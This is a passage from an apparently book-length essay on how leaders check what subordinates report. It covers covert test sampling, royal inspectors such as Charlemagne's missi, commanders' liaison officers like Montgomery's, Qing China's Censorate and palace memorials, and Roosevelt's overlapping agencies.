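| 10 percent | 22 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 45 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 230 | 299 |

The last column is for leaders whose tests have found nothing. After thirty clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. A few tests are enough to reveal a gross failure, which is why GAO could learn something from only four applicants. If the marketplace had been stopping half of all such applications, the chance of four approvals in a row would have been only about 6 percent.

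These numbers hold only if the leader draws the cases at random and the testers notice every failure. If testers notice only half, a failure rate of 10 percent looks like 5 percent, and the leader needs 45 tests instead of 22. Thirty tests at one branch are also weak evidence about the other branches. The method does not work for rare but disastrous failures, because nobody will run thousands of tests to find a fault that occurs once in a thousand cases. For those it is better to create the dangerous case deliberately, as the airport testers did, although this does not give a failure rate.

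### Leaks, entrapment and trust

Covert tests can leak to the staff being tested. A 2009 report by the Homeland Security inspector general, covered by Defense Daily, described a message sent over a TSA network during covert testing. The message warned staff that the testers altered their boarding passes and travelled as a couple, and that the woman's identity card showed someone of a different ethnicity. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests were compromised. Had the testers continued, their results would have depended on whether screeners had read the warning, and would not have shown how well they normally check passengers.

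Very few people should know about a test, though someone must be able to stop it if a guard draws a gun. Testers and scenarios should change often. A leak usually shows up as results that improve as testing goes on. Staff fail the first tests of the day and pass the later ones, or sites tested in the second week do much better than those tested in the first.

A second objection is entrapment, which means inducing people to do wrong when they otherwise would not have. The objection is valid when a tester begs a clerk to bend a rule, or offers a bribe far larger than any real customer would. Testers can avoid entrapment by presenting an ordinary opportunity and leaving the next step to the person tested. GAO's applicants did roughly this when two of them stayed off the line while their brokers dealt with the marketplace's call centre. The brokers got the applications through with invalid Social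 Security numbers.

The objection about trust is harder to answer, because any unfamiliar customer might now be a spy. An employer can avoid some of the damage by telling staff that covert tests take place, without saying when. This probably also deters more misconduct than keeping the programme secret. Researchers who send actors to doctors' surgeries often ask the doctors for consent months beforehand, and the doctors then do not know which patient is the actor. People will still dislike being deceived, especially if the results go into their personnel files.

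Another reason to keep single results out of those files is statistical. Suppose 100 employees each mishandle 10 percent of cases, and each faces one test. About ten will fail, though they are no worse at the job than the rest. The leader has learned a good deal about the procedure but almost nothing about the individuals, so the money is better spent on fixing the procedure and testing it again.

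## Sending trusted people to look: royal inspectors and commanders' liaison officers

A covert test answers a question the leader has already thought of. A ruler who suspects that something is wrong in a distant province but does not know what, or a general who has heard nothing from one wing of his army for hours, needs someone there who can decide what matters. Leaders have usually sent a trusted envoy who owes his position to them and reports back to them directly.

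That personal debt makes the envoy largely independent of the people he checks. But he still depends on the leader, and may tell him what he hopes to hear if he knows what that is.

### Choices to make before the envoy leaves

Sending one envoy is cheap and quick, but the leader cannot easily tell an honest report from one a governor has paid for. Suppose each envoy has a 20 percent chance of taking a governor's bribe, and two envoys sent together report separately.

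| Whom the leader sends | Only a false account arrives | Two accounts conflict | Only honest accounts arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One envoy | 20 percent | Cannot happen | 80 percent |
| Two who decide independently | 4 percent | 32 percent | 64 percent |
| Two friends: if one takes the bribe, there is a 50 percent chance that the other does | 10 percent | 20 percent | 70 percent |

When two envoys report separately, conflicts between their reports show the leader where to look again. In a joint report, the envoys would settle their differences before the leader heard of them. But sending pairs costs twice as much, so the same budget covers half as many places.

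An envoy can live beside the governor or pass through. A resident learns what is normal and can notice slow changes, but he has to get on with his neighbours for years. A roving envoy has less time to make friends but is easier to fool. China's touring censors and the plenipotentiaries Soviet leaders sent to the villages were roving envoys.

Poor envoys stay loyal because they depend on the leader for everything, but a modest bribe may be worth more to them than a year's pay. Rich envoys need the money less, but they have estates, relatives and ambitions of their own. The kings of Joseon Korea generally chose young officials of low or middle rank as secret inspectors, partly because such men had fewer connections with local officials. The inspectors travelled incognito and could remove local officials in the king's name.

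The hardest choice is whether to let the envoy give orders. If he can only report, the governor may wait for him to leave, but the envoy's mistakes do little damage. An envoy who can give orders may stop an abuse on the spot, but the governor's staff then have a second person to obey. Once he has given orders, he also has a reason to report that they worked.

### The King's Eye

Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, tells a story about the boyhood of Cyrus the Great, who founded the Persian empire. Cyrus plays at being king with other boys and appoints some as builders, some as bodyguards, and one as the "king's eye".

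Xenophon gives a fuller account in *Cyropaedia*, a partly fictional life of Cyrus written in the fourth century BC. He writes that an inspector toured the provinces with an army every year. The inspector helped any satrap, or provincial governor, who needed help and humbled any who was growing rebellious. He also dealt with those who neglected to collect the taxes, protect the inhabitants or keep the land under cultivation, and he reported to the king whatever he could not put right. Xenophon counts the king's eye among these inspectors, along with the king's sons and brothers. People often heard that an inspector was coming, but sometimes the king called him back before he arrived. If satraps prepared for those visits too, the king got some of the benefit of an inspection without carrying it out.

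Elsewhere in the same book, Xenophon denies that the king chose any one man to be his eye. He argues that a single man would see little, that everyone else would take the appointment as an order to pay no attention, and that people would know whom to avoid. This is a good argument against relying on one known checker. Xenophon says the king instead listened to anyone who claimed to have seen something important, and rewarded useful reports so generously that many people looked for things to tell him. But a king who rewards reports will also get invented ones, and Xenophon does not explain how this king recognized them.

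Modern scholars disagree about whether the King's Eye was a real office. In Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Courts and Courtiers i. In the Median and Achaemenid periods*, the historian Muhammad Dandamayev describes the king's "eyes" and "ears" as secret agents, independent of the satraps, who reported seditious words and acts directly to the king. He also says each satrap had a royal secretary who served as a resident check on him. According to *Eye of the King*, an article on the ancient history website Livius, the Eyes had defined regions, where they had greater powers than the satraps. The Athenians certainly knew the title, because Aristophanes put a King's Eye on stage in a comedy of 425 BC, and the joke would have failed if the audience had never heard of one.

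There is reason to doubt that the Eye was a formal office, because nearly all the evidence is Greek. The Persian title that modern writers give for it, *spasaka*, is a guess. The "ears" have slightly better support, because an Aramaic petition from Elephantine in Egypt, written around 410 BC, lists officials whose title means "listeners". *The Eyes of the Lord* (Oppenheim, 1968) treats informers and secret agents as an established social practice that people projected onto the supernatural as demons or as the "Eyes of the Lord". That makes royal informers more plausible but doesn't prove that any of them held the title of Eye. The kings very probably sent inspectors, but the Greeks may have turned a loose description into an office.

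Plutarch, writing about five centuries after the battle of Cunaxa in 401 BC, names Artasyrus as a holder of the title King's Eye. In his account, Artasyrus told Artaxerxes II after the battle that the king's rebel brother was dead, and the king sent thirty men with torches to make sure.

### Charlemagne's missi

Much better evidence survives for the *missi dominici*, "the lord's envoys", whom Charlemagne sent through the Frankish empire. Counts governed its districts and presided over the courts, so anyone a count had wronged had to ask that same count for justice. Frankish kings had used envoys before, but Charlemagne made the system more regular in 802, two years after becoming emperor.

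The missi usually travelled in pairs, a lay lord with a bishop or an abbot, and each pair had a fixed circuit. The churchman could examine monasteries and clergy, while the lord understood counts and armies. They also came from different hierarchies, which should have made it harder for one patron to control both.

In his instructions of 802, Charlemagne told the missi to take an oath of loyalty from every male over twelve. They were also to find out whether counts, judges and clergy were doing their duty, and to hear complaints from churches, widows, orphans and the poor. They were to correct injustices together with the local count and refer whatever they could not settle to the emperor in writing. Xenophon's inspectors likewise corrected what they could and reported the rest. Working with the count is sensible when he has made an honest mistake, but awkward when the complaint is about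 him.

According to the annals of Lorsch, a chronicle from the time, Charlemagne did not want to send the poorer vassals of his palace to do justice that year, because people would offer them gifts. He chose archbishops, bishops, abbots, dukes and counts, who had no need to take gifts at the expense of the innocent.

Theodulf, the bishop of Orléans, was offered bribes when he toured southern Gaul as a missus in about 798, and he described them in a poem. One man promised him an antique silver vessel decorated with the deeds of Hercules if he would help destroy the documents that proved certain people free. Theodulf writes that he refused such bribes and accepted only small presents of food, so as not to give offence, but we have only his word for this.

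Wealthy magnates still had interests of their own to protect. As early as 802, Stephen, the count of Paris, was one of the two missi for the circuit around Paris, so he had to inspect his own county. In 825 Charlemagne's son Louis the Pious gave most circuits to the archbishop of the province. By the middle of the century, bishops and counts routinely served as missi in districts where they already held land and office. This can be read as decay, since the people who needed inspecting were now the inspectors. But people might have ignored a stranger from the palace, whereas a powerful neighbour could at least make a count appear in court. Using local men probably helped the emperor enforce his orders but made him less likely to hear when those orders had failed.

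The counts also learned to wait for the missi to leave. In about 806, four missi wrote to the counts on their circuit and warned them against telling complainants to keep quiet until the missi had passed. Near the end of his reign, Charlemagne set the rounds for January, April, July and October. The poor then knew when to bring a complaint, but the counts also knew how long they had to keep people silent.

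Nobody can say how much injustice the missi prevented. Charlemagne and his successors kept issuing orders against the same abuses, which suggests the missi had limited success.

### Napoleon's aides

Generals kept sending trusted people to look long after kings had set up permanent offices. Griffin (1985), in *The Directed Telescope*, surveyed the military practice for the US Army, from Alexander the Great to the Arab-Israeli wars. The title is the historian Martin van Creveld's term for a trusted officer, or a small group of them, whom a commander can send to look at any part of his own army when he needs to know more than the regular reports contain.

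Napoleon relied heavily on routine reports but often found them short of detail. They also tended to omit leadership and morale or to describe them with bias. He therefore also kept a group of officers who answered only to him. Some were generals, whom he sent on the larger missions. The other six to thirteen were junior officers he picked himself, often from noble families with a military tradition. Formally, the junior officers needed only two years' service with troops, but they also had to be fit, discreet and able to get along with commanders who outranked them.

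Napoleon's orders to an aide named Lebrun show how broad the questions could be. Lebrun was to visit an army corps and begin with its commander, a duke, then describe the infantry, artillery, transport, stores and hospitals, along with any rumours going around. The corps would have reported on most of these subjects itself, so Napoleon could compare the two accounts. The duke's own staff were unlikely to pass on the rumours or a frank opinion of him. General Bertrand's orders were narrower. He was to leave at dawn for Worms, check the preparations for the Guard to cross the river, and go on to see whether another place was ready for a siege.

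Commanders have also set fixed times for such reports. In the First World War, George Marshall, then chief of operations of the American First Army, sent captains and lieutenants forward with the attacking divisions. Each carried six pigeons and had orders to release birds at seven and nine in the morning and three in the afternoon, carrying the position of the front line and a few words about the fighting. When reports are due at fixed times, staff at headquarters can compare several divisions at the same moment and see when a report is missing.

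### Montgomery's liaison officers

Bernard Montgomery, who led the British 21st Army Group in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, ran the best-documented system of this kind. Griffin traces it to the aftermath of the battle of Passchendaele in the First World War, when Montgomery supposedly overheard a senior staff officer ask why nobody had told him what conditions the soldiers were fighting in. Writers tell the story in several versions, so it may be more useful for explaining what Montgomery feared than as a record of what happened.

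He chose the officers himself. Most were majors and all had seen combat, so they could judge whether a unit was tired or merely complaining. Most did not want a military career, which must have made it easier to risk angering a general. No more than six to eight reported to him at a time. They lived with him at his forward headquarters, and he let them speak freely.

The officers attended the morning briefing, drove to their sectors and returned to report the same day. A Canadian major, Dick Malone, had instructions to bring back "no highlights, exact details". Montgomery wanted to know how far forward the patrols were, where the real front line ran, and where each battalion and company had its command post. He also asked about ammunition, morale, prisoners, casualties, what the commander had done that day and what he planned for the next.

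A division may report, for example, that it has reached a river when only a patrol has seen it. If the liaison officer finds the nearest company command post two miles short of the river, Montgomery can raise that discrepancy with the division.

Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, watched the officers report to Montgomery one evening in March 1945. They came in one after another for nearly two hours, each from a different part of the front, and Montgomery questioned them closely. Churchill thought this was an invaluable cross-check on the reports from the headquarters. The questioning mattered because an officer who had spent the day with a persuasive general might come back with that general's opinions. According to Griffin, a high percentage of the liaison officers died in action.

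Griffin concludes that directed telescopes have been instrumental in effective command, but his evidence cannot show how much they contributed. The army office that requested the study asked how units with such officers compared with units without them. Griffin mostly gives examples of famous commanders, many of whom won, and draws on memoirs and biographies that tend to admire them. His main contrasting case is the British disaster on the Somme in 1916, which he attributes partly to the lack of such a system. But a liaison officer might not have got back through the shellfire any faster than the other messengers.

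### Hentsch at the Marne

Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, one of the most notorious envoys in military history, set out with unclear instructions in September 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, was in Luxembourg, far behind the armies he had sent into France, and heard little from them. British and French troops were moving into a gap between Alexander von Kluck's First Army and Karl von Bülow's Second Army. On 8 September Moltke sent Hentsch, a member of his staff, by car to visit five army headquarters in turn.

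Moltke gave the instructions orally, and the two men later described them differently. Hentsch said he could give orders in Moltke's name if the armies on the right had begun to fall back. In Moltke's narrower version, if a retreat had already become necessary, Hentsch was to tell the First Army which direction to take so that the gap would close.

Hentsch reached Bülow that evening and found him gloomy about his exhausted army. The next morning, after Hentsch had driven on, Bülow decided to retreat. Around midday Hentsch arrived at the First Army, where the chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, told him that the army was beating the French. Hentsch replied that the Second Army was already withdrawing, invoked his full powers and told the First Army to withdraw as well. He did not speak to Kluck, who was close by. The Germans fell back to the river Aisne and lost their hope of a quick victory.

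German staff officers from higher headquarters had long carried authority beyond their rank, which helps explain why an army obeyed a lieutenant colonel. Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, had placed trusted officers with each field army to supplement its official reports by private letter. Griffin notes that these men had far more authority than earlier aides.

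Historians still disagree about how responsible Hentsch was for the retreat. Kuhl, who wrote a history of the campaign, believed that the First Army had been close to winning and that Hentsch had thrown the victory away. Hentsch asked for an official inquiry, which found in 1917 that he had not exceeded his powers. His defenders add that Bülow had made his own decision, and that the First Army could have been cut off if it had stayed. They mainly blame Moltke, who neither went himself nor wrote the orders down.

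The defence is fairly convincing about the order to Kluck's First Army, since the neighbouring Second Army was already retreating by then. It is less convincing about the evening before, when Hentsch's pessimism may have helped Bülow decide to retreat. An envoy sent only to observe could have had the same influence. But Hentsch both brought the First Army its news of the Second and gave it an order based on that news, and Kuhl had no quick way to check either the news or Hentsch's authority. Moltke did not hear Hentsch's own account until the 10th, when it was too late to overrule him.

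Ulysses Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, had prepared his aides better. On the eve of the battle of Petersburg, he asked them to discuss his orders with him until they knew what he would want in every likely situation. If an emergency left no time to contact headquarters, they were to explain his views to the commanders and urge them to act. A leader today can prepare an envoy with half a page stating what the envoy may order, under what conditions, whom he must speak to first, and what happens if the local chief refuses.

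### The charge of spying

Commanders have often complained that such officers are spies. Phantom was a British regiment whose patrols radioed news from the front straight to higher headquarters. During the Normandy campaign, a senior American greeted one of its liaison officers with "What the hell are you doing here?" George Patton's U.S. Third Army used a cavalry group in much the same way, and some of his subordinates compared its officers to the Gestapo. They especially disliked that Patton's staff often knew more than the staffs of the corps between him and the front.

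The complaint also has practical grounds. Joseph Joffre, the French commander at the start of the First World War, sent young captains and majors to inspect units and see whether commanders were carrying out his orders. Many commanders lost their posts after unfavourable reports. A general whose career can end because of a captain's impression has good reason to hide problems from the captain, and perhaps to avoid sensible risks that might look bad. A chief with fresh news from every battalion may also start giving the orders himself. Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander, praised the American information service after the war but warned that handling it carelessly could damage relations between commanders at different levels.

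Armies have tried several ways to reduce commanders' resentment of these observers. Most chose tactful young officers of low rank, who could not easily pose as a rival authority. Montgomery's liaison officers did not gossip. Phantom allowed its officers to send facts but not conclusions, and required every message to name its source. It also passed news to neighbouring divisions and the intermediate corps, so the units it observed benefited. Resentment faded once commanders found this useful, and some of Patton's divisions eventually asked for Phantom patrols.

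Some of the remedies weaken the check. Patton's patrols could send nothing until the division's operations officer or someone on his staff had approved it, which reassured the division but also let it remove bad news. Phantom usually named a staff officer or the local unit's commander as its source, so much of what it sent was the unit's own account, delivered faster. The speed was still valuable, and in the American sector information usually got through within half an hour of the event. Patrols that listened in on their own side's radio traffic were closer to an independent source, because they heard what units told one another.

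Montgomery's method seems better when the leader doubts his subordinates' reports. Malone was to see the commander personally and give him the report. A commander who hears the findings cannot stop the report, but he can correct a mistake or add an explanation, and he has less reason to imagine something worse.

Units also resent envoys less once they know them. In the First World War, German staff officers visited the same section of the front every week with a questionnaire on morale, supplies and fortifications. The units came to accept them and told them more. But envoys who become friendly with a unit can lose their independence, which is one reason to rotate them. An early sign is that their reports stop differing from the regular ones. The envoy may be copying the regular reports, or those reports may have become accurate. A leader can find out by occasionally sending a second officer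 to the same unit without showing him the first one's report.

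## Letting officials write to the ruler directly: China's Censorate and secret palace memorials

An envoy learns about a province only while he is there. The officials who work there know more, but their regular reports go first to superiors whom the reports may incriminate. Chinese emperors therefore let some officials write to them directly. Members of the *Censorate*, a public office, had a duty to accuse other officials of misconduct. From the late seventeenth century, selected officials could also send the emperor a *palace memorial*, a private report that he answered in his own hand.

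### Junior men with the right to accuse

The English name "Censorate" comes from the censors of ancient Rome, a comparison that the historian Charles Hucker considered misleading, according to *The Qing Censorate*. Chinese censors were traditionally responsible for impeachment, which meant accusing officials, and remonstrance, which meant telling the emperor that he was wrong. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644), the subject of Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China*, had about 110 investigating censors. They held only the seventh of nine ranks, the same as a county magistrate, but any of them could impeach a minister without permission from the heads of the Censorate. A junior censor had fewer protégés to protect than a minister, and a successful impeachment could make his career.

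The Ming court also sent censors to tour the provinces, usually one to each province for a year. A touring censor checked accounts, granaries and prisons, questioned officials and heard complaints. He settled small matters on the spot and referred large ones to the emperor. The provincial authorities could not give him orders. But from the fifteenth century the court appointed governors to coordinate whole provinces. It gave them Censorate titles, like those of the touring censors who inspected them, so that they could deal with the censors more easily.

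Censors depended on the emperor to protect them, and in the 1620s the Tianqi emperor did not. He took little interest in government and left much of it to a eunuch, Wei Zhongxian. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior member of the Censorate, sent the emperor a memorial accusing Wei of 24 crimes. According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor told another eunuch, an ally of Wei, to read it aloud, and the eunuch left out the crucial passages. The emperor rebuked Yang. The next year Wei's agents arrested Yang and five others, several of them censors or officials with similar duties, and all six died in prison. More deaths followed in 1626, while Wei's supporters took over posts in the Censorate. Wei lost power only after the emperor died in 1627 and the next emperor turned against him.

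Yang had the right to accuse Wei, but he could not make sure the emperor heard what he had written. A leader who sets up such a channel should open the reports personally, or at least let the writers confirm what arrived.

### How a censor brought down a grand secretary

The Qing dynasty, whose Manchu rulers took Beijing in 1644, kept the Censorate but ended the provincial tours in 1661. *Three Impeachments*, a history of the censor Guo Xiu, shows that Qing censors still needed encouragement from the throne.

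In 1687 the Kangxi emperor worried that "the avenues for airing views seem to be blocked". He proposed to let censors bring charges on hearsay again, without naming a source, since nobody who had taken a bribe would admit it. Mingju, the most powerful of his grand secretaries, objected that men with grudges would invent accusations, and the emperor answered only "Noted". The objection was self-serving, but it had some merit because censors were not allowed to investigate their own charges, so without a source it would be harder to tell a sound rumour from a malicious one.

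Guo, a recently promoted censor, took the hint. On 24 February 1688 he submitted a short and rather general attack on Jin Fu, the director of river works, for spending millions without taming the Yellow River. The emperor asked him in front of the court whether his memorial mentioned any courtiers who interfered in river matters. Guo said it did not. Within days he submitted a second memorial, with eight charges against Mingju.

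One charge was that the emperor had told his ministers to punish whoever had recommended a corrupt governor for office, but the order drafted under Mingju's direction left this out. Guo also alleged that Mingju made men who wanted to become censors promise to consult him before they submitted anything. The emperor dismissed Mingju and Jin Fu.

Many people in Guo's circle already suspected both men, but nobody had dared to accuse them. The emperor heard about these suspicions only after he had shown that he wanted to hear them. Guo's caution also makes sense as a test, since he could have stopped after the first memorial without having named anyone close to the throne.

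### Where palace memorials came from

Mingju could alter an order because he worked in the middle of the regular channel. Routine memorials passed through the Transmission Office and the Grand Secretariat, where officials read them and drafted the emperor's replies. A governor who wanted to accuse a grand secretary had to send the accusation through that secretary's office. The palace memorial avoided this problem. Its Chinese name, *zouzhe*, is easily confused with *zouben*, the name of an older document.

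| Document | Used for | Route | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine memorial (*tiben*) | Official business, under a seal of office | Transmission Office and Grand Secretariat | 1901 |
| *Zouben* | The writer's personal affairs, without a seal | Normally the Transmission Office | 1748 by the usual dating |
| Palace memorial (*zouzhe*) | Private news at first, later important business, without a seal | Directly to the palace | With the dynasty, in 1912 |

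*The confidential memorial system of the Ch'ing dynasty reconsidered* (Huang, 1994) dates the order that abolished the *zouben* to 14 January 1749, which fell in the Chinese year that mostly overlaps with 1748.

Historians long traced palace memorials to 1693, when two of the Kangxi emperor's bondservants, hereditary servants of the imperial household, added news about weather and prices to their formal greetings. After more than a hundred earlier examples came to light in the Beijing archives, Elliott's *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty* (2001) traced the practice to a few Manchu officials close to the emperor in the 1670s and 1680s. Elliott thinks it began as a way for the emperor to keep informed about the palace and the capital as well as the provinces.

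The oldest document that may be a palace memorial, from January 1674, lists goods that had left the palace storehouses. Eunuchs had taken 80 ermine pelts, a copper basin and other things, each time citing an order from the emperor. Elliott isn't certain that the list counts as a palace memorial, and he wonders why the emperor would have cared about such details. Perhaps it was because only the emperor knew whether he had given those orders.

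Writing to the emperor privately did not make officials candid. In 1689, while Kangxi was touring the south, the grand secretary Isangga wrote to him from Beijing that roadside traders in Shandong, a province on the emperor's route, were saying Kangxi had surpassed the sage kings of antiquity. Kangxi answered eight of Isangga's eleven surviving memorials with one word, "Acknowledged".

The Kangxi emperor did not always choose informants with clean reputations. According to *Three Impeachments*, Guo's third impeachment accused three scholars at court of corruption. One of them, Wang Hongxu, often served Kangxi as a personal spy.

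The privilege spread slowly at first, reaching ordinary Chinese officials only about ten years after the bondservants. Kangxi's son, the Yongzheng emperor, then extended it to many more people. The main archive catalogues of Manchu-language memorials list 91 writers for Kangxi's six-decade reign and 271 for Yongzheng's thirteen years.

### The route of one memorial

Suppose a governor in 1725 suspects that a colleague's granaries are half empty. He has to write the memorial himself, because a clerk might leak it. He locks it in a box, or seals it in an envelope with glue and wax, and gives it to his own servant instead of the imperial post. The package was also wrapped in yellow silk, according to Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial*.

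The servant hands in the package at a small office by the gate of the inner palace. The emperor reads the memorial and writes his reply on it in red, at the front, between the lines or at the end. He may write a single word, a reprimand or a further question. The memorial then goes straight back to the governor, who has to return it to the palace at the end of the year.

Yongzheng ordered this return on 29 December 1722, two weeks after he took the throne, and Elliott thinks the palace memorials became a system only then. The rule prevented governors from keeping the emperor's handwriting to impress or threaten people. It also gave the emperor a file of both sides of the correspondence, so he could compare what a governor wrote in March with what he wrote in November.

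The secrecy of palace memorials slowed them somewhat. Until 1728, routine memorials from the provinces tended to reach the capital sooner. But secrecy also gave the emperor some freedom, because a private reply did not set a precedent that would bind him later.

### Why lying was risky

A governor was rarely the only person in his province who could write to the emperor. Depending on the period and the province, the lieutenant governor who managed its finances, the provincial judge, the education commissioner and the generals of the garrison could write too. Most of the civil officials were outsiders, since the law barred them from serving in their home provinces. None of them could see what the others wrote. A governor who wanted to hide a famine, or falsely report one, had to guess what his colleagues would report or ask them to join the deception, and any colleague he asked might inform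 the emperor.

Much of what these officials sent was useful because it was routine. Huang's notes record that Kangxi asked for reports on local weather in 1686. He wrote on a 1709 memorial, which Elliott quotes in Manchu, that the sender should include current grain and wheat prices from then on. Under the Qianlong emperor (r. 1735–1796), provinces sent monthly lists of the highest and lowest grain prices in each prefecture, and also reported how deeply rain had soaked into the soil.

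Reports of weather, harvests and grain prices are hard to fake consistently. A drought leaves dry ground, then a poor harvest and then expensive grain. Prices should also rise across the provincial border, because merchants take grain to wherever it sells best. A governor who invents a drought has to falsify several series of numbers for months, and a comparison with a neighbouring province's figures could still expose him. *清代旱涝灾害奏报刍议* (Wan, Sun and Zhang, 2023) describes how the government also set deadlines for reporting droughts and floods and required officials to verify them. But the counties sent their price lists up through the governor, so the lists worked as a cross-check only where someone outside his control also reported.

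A secret shared by several officials might come out quickly. If four officials know about a fraud and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping quiet in any given year, the chance that all four keep quiet for a year is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. That chance falls to 7 percent over three years and about 0.2 percent over seven. These figures assume that each official decides independently and makes a new decision every year.

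When reports conflicted, the emperor still had to choose between them. Miao (2004), in *乾隆朝黃梅案中民意的塑造及其影響*, describes a 1786 investigation into missing stocks in Zhejiang province. The Qianlong emperor told the education commissioner, Dou Guangnai, to look into them. Dou oversaw schools and examinations, but he also had a duty to write to the throne in secret. The emperor had also sent the minister of revenue, expecting the two men to check each other.

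The minister largely accepted the provincial officials' version, and an even more senior investigator backed it. Qianlong believed the higher-ranking men and dismissed Dou for making false accusations. Dou was vindicated only when the emperor saw receipts for illegal levies, which Dou had collected from people in Pingyang, one of the counties he had named. Anyone using such a channel should send documents along with an accusation, and a leader should ask for them before deciding whom to believe.

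### The Gansu relief fraud

The channel failed for seven years in Gansu, a poor, dry province in the north-west. In 1774 the province got permission to sell a junior academic title for grain to fill its granaries. Officials under the lieutenant governor, Wang Danwang, took silver instead and kept much of it. To explain the missing grain, they reported a drought every year and claimed to have distributed the grain as relief.

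Qianlong was suspicious almost immediately and asked how such a poor province could have so many buyers and so much spare grain. But he put these questions to the governor-general who had proposed the sales, and the governor-general explained the difficulties away. In 1777 the emperor sent investigators, and the granaries looked full to them. Local officials had apparently laid boards inside the bins and spread grain on top, which an inspector could have discovered by pushing a pole into the grain.

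By the calculation above, someone should have talked within two or three years. But the officials did not decide separately, because the fraud paid nearly all of them, from the governor-general down to the county magistrates. Gansu also had one fewer potential informant than most provinces, because its governor-general also did the governor's job.

In the usual account, reports of rain exposed them. When a rebellion broke out in Gansu in 1781, the Qianlong emperor sent commanders from Beijing, including Heshen and Agui. They mentioned rain in their reports, Agui because it was delaying his troops. Qianlong asked why a province that had reported drought year after year was now so wet, and he ordered Agui to investigate.

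The rain was probably not the only clue, since one wet season doesn't disprove several dry years. Wang Danwang's successor had also offered 40,000 taels (ounces of silver) towards the cost of the campaign, a surprising sum for an official in a supposedly ruined province. The investigation implicated more than a hundred officials, and the emperor had more than fifty of them executed.

The commanders' reports were valuable because the commanders had no share in the fraud and nobody had asked them about drought. They had come to fight a rebellion and mentioned the weather only because it affected the campaign. A leader can look for similar evidence in reports written for another purpose, such as delivery records or repair bills.

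In *乾隆朝官員貪腐原因新探*, a study of the Gansu case, Li blames the Qianlong emperor's wish for more personal control than he could exercise. Palace memorials were one of his means of control. The case supports this view, because Qianlong asked the right questions in 1774 but had no one independent to answer them.

### The sorcery scare of 1768

An emperor could also get false reports by pressing officials too hard for the truth. In 1768 rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing men's souls by clipping the ends of their queues, the braids that the Manchus required Chinese men to wear. The historian Philip Kuhn tells the story in *Soulstealers* (1990).

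Governors in the lower Yangzi region, where the scare began, treated it as a popular panic and did not report it. That summer the governor of Shandong, farther north, wrote that beggars had confessed to clipping queues for master sorcerers in the south. Qianlong suspected sedition, because the queue was a sign of submission to the dynasty, and he took the southern governors' silence for a cover-up. He demanded arrests, and in his red-ink replies he scolded governors who found no suspects.

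The governors then found suspects, and officials tortured beggars and wandering monks until they confessed. Some of the confessions seemed to support one another, but this was weak evidence because the court had sent names from the Shandong confessions to other provinces, so interrogators there knew which names to ask about. When the emperor's senior ministers questioned prisoners again that autumn, many withdrew their confessions, and the stories proved unreliable. Qianlong ended the hunt without catching any master sorcerer. He demoted the governor of Shandong, who had assured him that the first confessions had come without torture.

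The emperor explained that he was stopping the hunt to spare the people further trouble. Tanii, in *乾隆時代の一広域犯罪事件と国家の対応*, calls this a convenient excuse and argues that the authorities could not have caught scattered offenders among the many people then travelling around China. Kuhn treats the conspiracy as imaginary, which fits the collapse of the confessions better. Both historians agree that the emperor did not get the culprits he wanted, despite his anger.

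The privacy of the channel may have made matters worse, because a governor who doubted the whole story saw the emperor's angry replies to him but not other governors' doubts. Qianlong could have learned more by asking each governor for evidence against the story as well as for it, and by accepting "we found nothing" as an answer. He could also have ordered the second questioning before he sent the names to other provinces.

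### Too many letters

The emperor's time limited how many reports he could use. About 33,000 palace memorials survive from Yongzheng's reign, or roughly seven a day. He wrote that he often dealt with 20 or 30 in a day and sometimes with 50 or 60. At ten minutes each, 60 memorials would take ten hours, on top of his routine business. At the same pace, a company head who lets 200 people write to her once a month would need about 33 hours a month to read and answer them. If she had ten hours, she could invite about 60 people, or ask them all to write less often.

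The Qing court gave the emperor help in handling palace memorials. From the 1730s the Grand Council, a small group of his closest ministers, had them copied for its files, and it eventually took over transmitting them too, so more people could read them. In 1738 the court also published a selection of memorials that more than 230 officials had written during Yongzheng's reign. Anyone who wrote after that knew that strangers might one day read his report. Elliott judges that the system was much less private under Qianlong than before.

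Late in Qianlong's reign, Heshen, who had reported the rain in Gansu, became the most powerful minister at court. According to Huang, Heshen demanded copies of the confidential memorials. Officials who wanted to accuse him then faced much the same difficulty as those who had wanted to accuse Mingju a century earlier.

The subject matter widened too. The National Palace Museum's *Palace Memorials with Imperial Rescripts in Vermilion Ink* lists military affairs, appointments, finance, agriculture and education among the topics. *具题与折奏之间* (Liu 2017) traces how officials moved more and more business from routine memorials to palace memorials after Qianlong's time, until palace memorials were ordinary official papers. By 1901, when the court ordered officials to move the rest, the palace memorial had become the regular channel.

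Private channels in other organizations can also fill up with ordinary requests, because people prefer to send these to whoever can grant them fastest. A leader can watch for this by sampling the letters every few months and counting how many contain something the regular reports left out.

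## Giving several bodies the same ground to cover

Palace memorials let a governor's colleagues inform on him, but those colleagues had other work and often little to gain by exposing him. A leader can give subordinates a motive to inform on each other by assigning two or more bodies the same task. If the bodies want each other's budgets or standing, they have a reason to look for what the others hide.

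### Roosevelt's rivals

Franklin Roosevelt, US president from 1933 to 1945, is the best-known user of this method. He often created a new agency for work that an existing department already did, and left the boundary between them vague. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, in the second volume of *The Age of Roosevelt*, called this a competitive approach to administration. Schlesinger thought it kept the big decisions in Roosevelt's hands and let him find out which subordinates were more able. It also brought Roosevelt information, because officials who disagreed about a boundary had to come to him and argue their case.

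Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins were the most famous rivals. Ickes, the secretary of the interior, also ran the Public Works Administration, which built dams, bridges and schools. The agency examined contracts slowly and carefully to keep out graft. Hopkins, who headed the Works Progress Administration from 1935, wanted to get unemployed people into jobs quickly. Roosevelt gave Ickes the projects that cost more than $25,000 and Hopkins the smaller ones. Hopkins is said to have got around the limit by splitting large projects into small ones.

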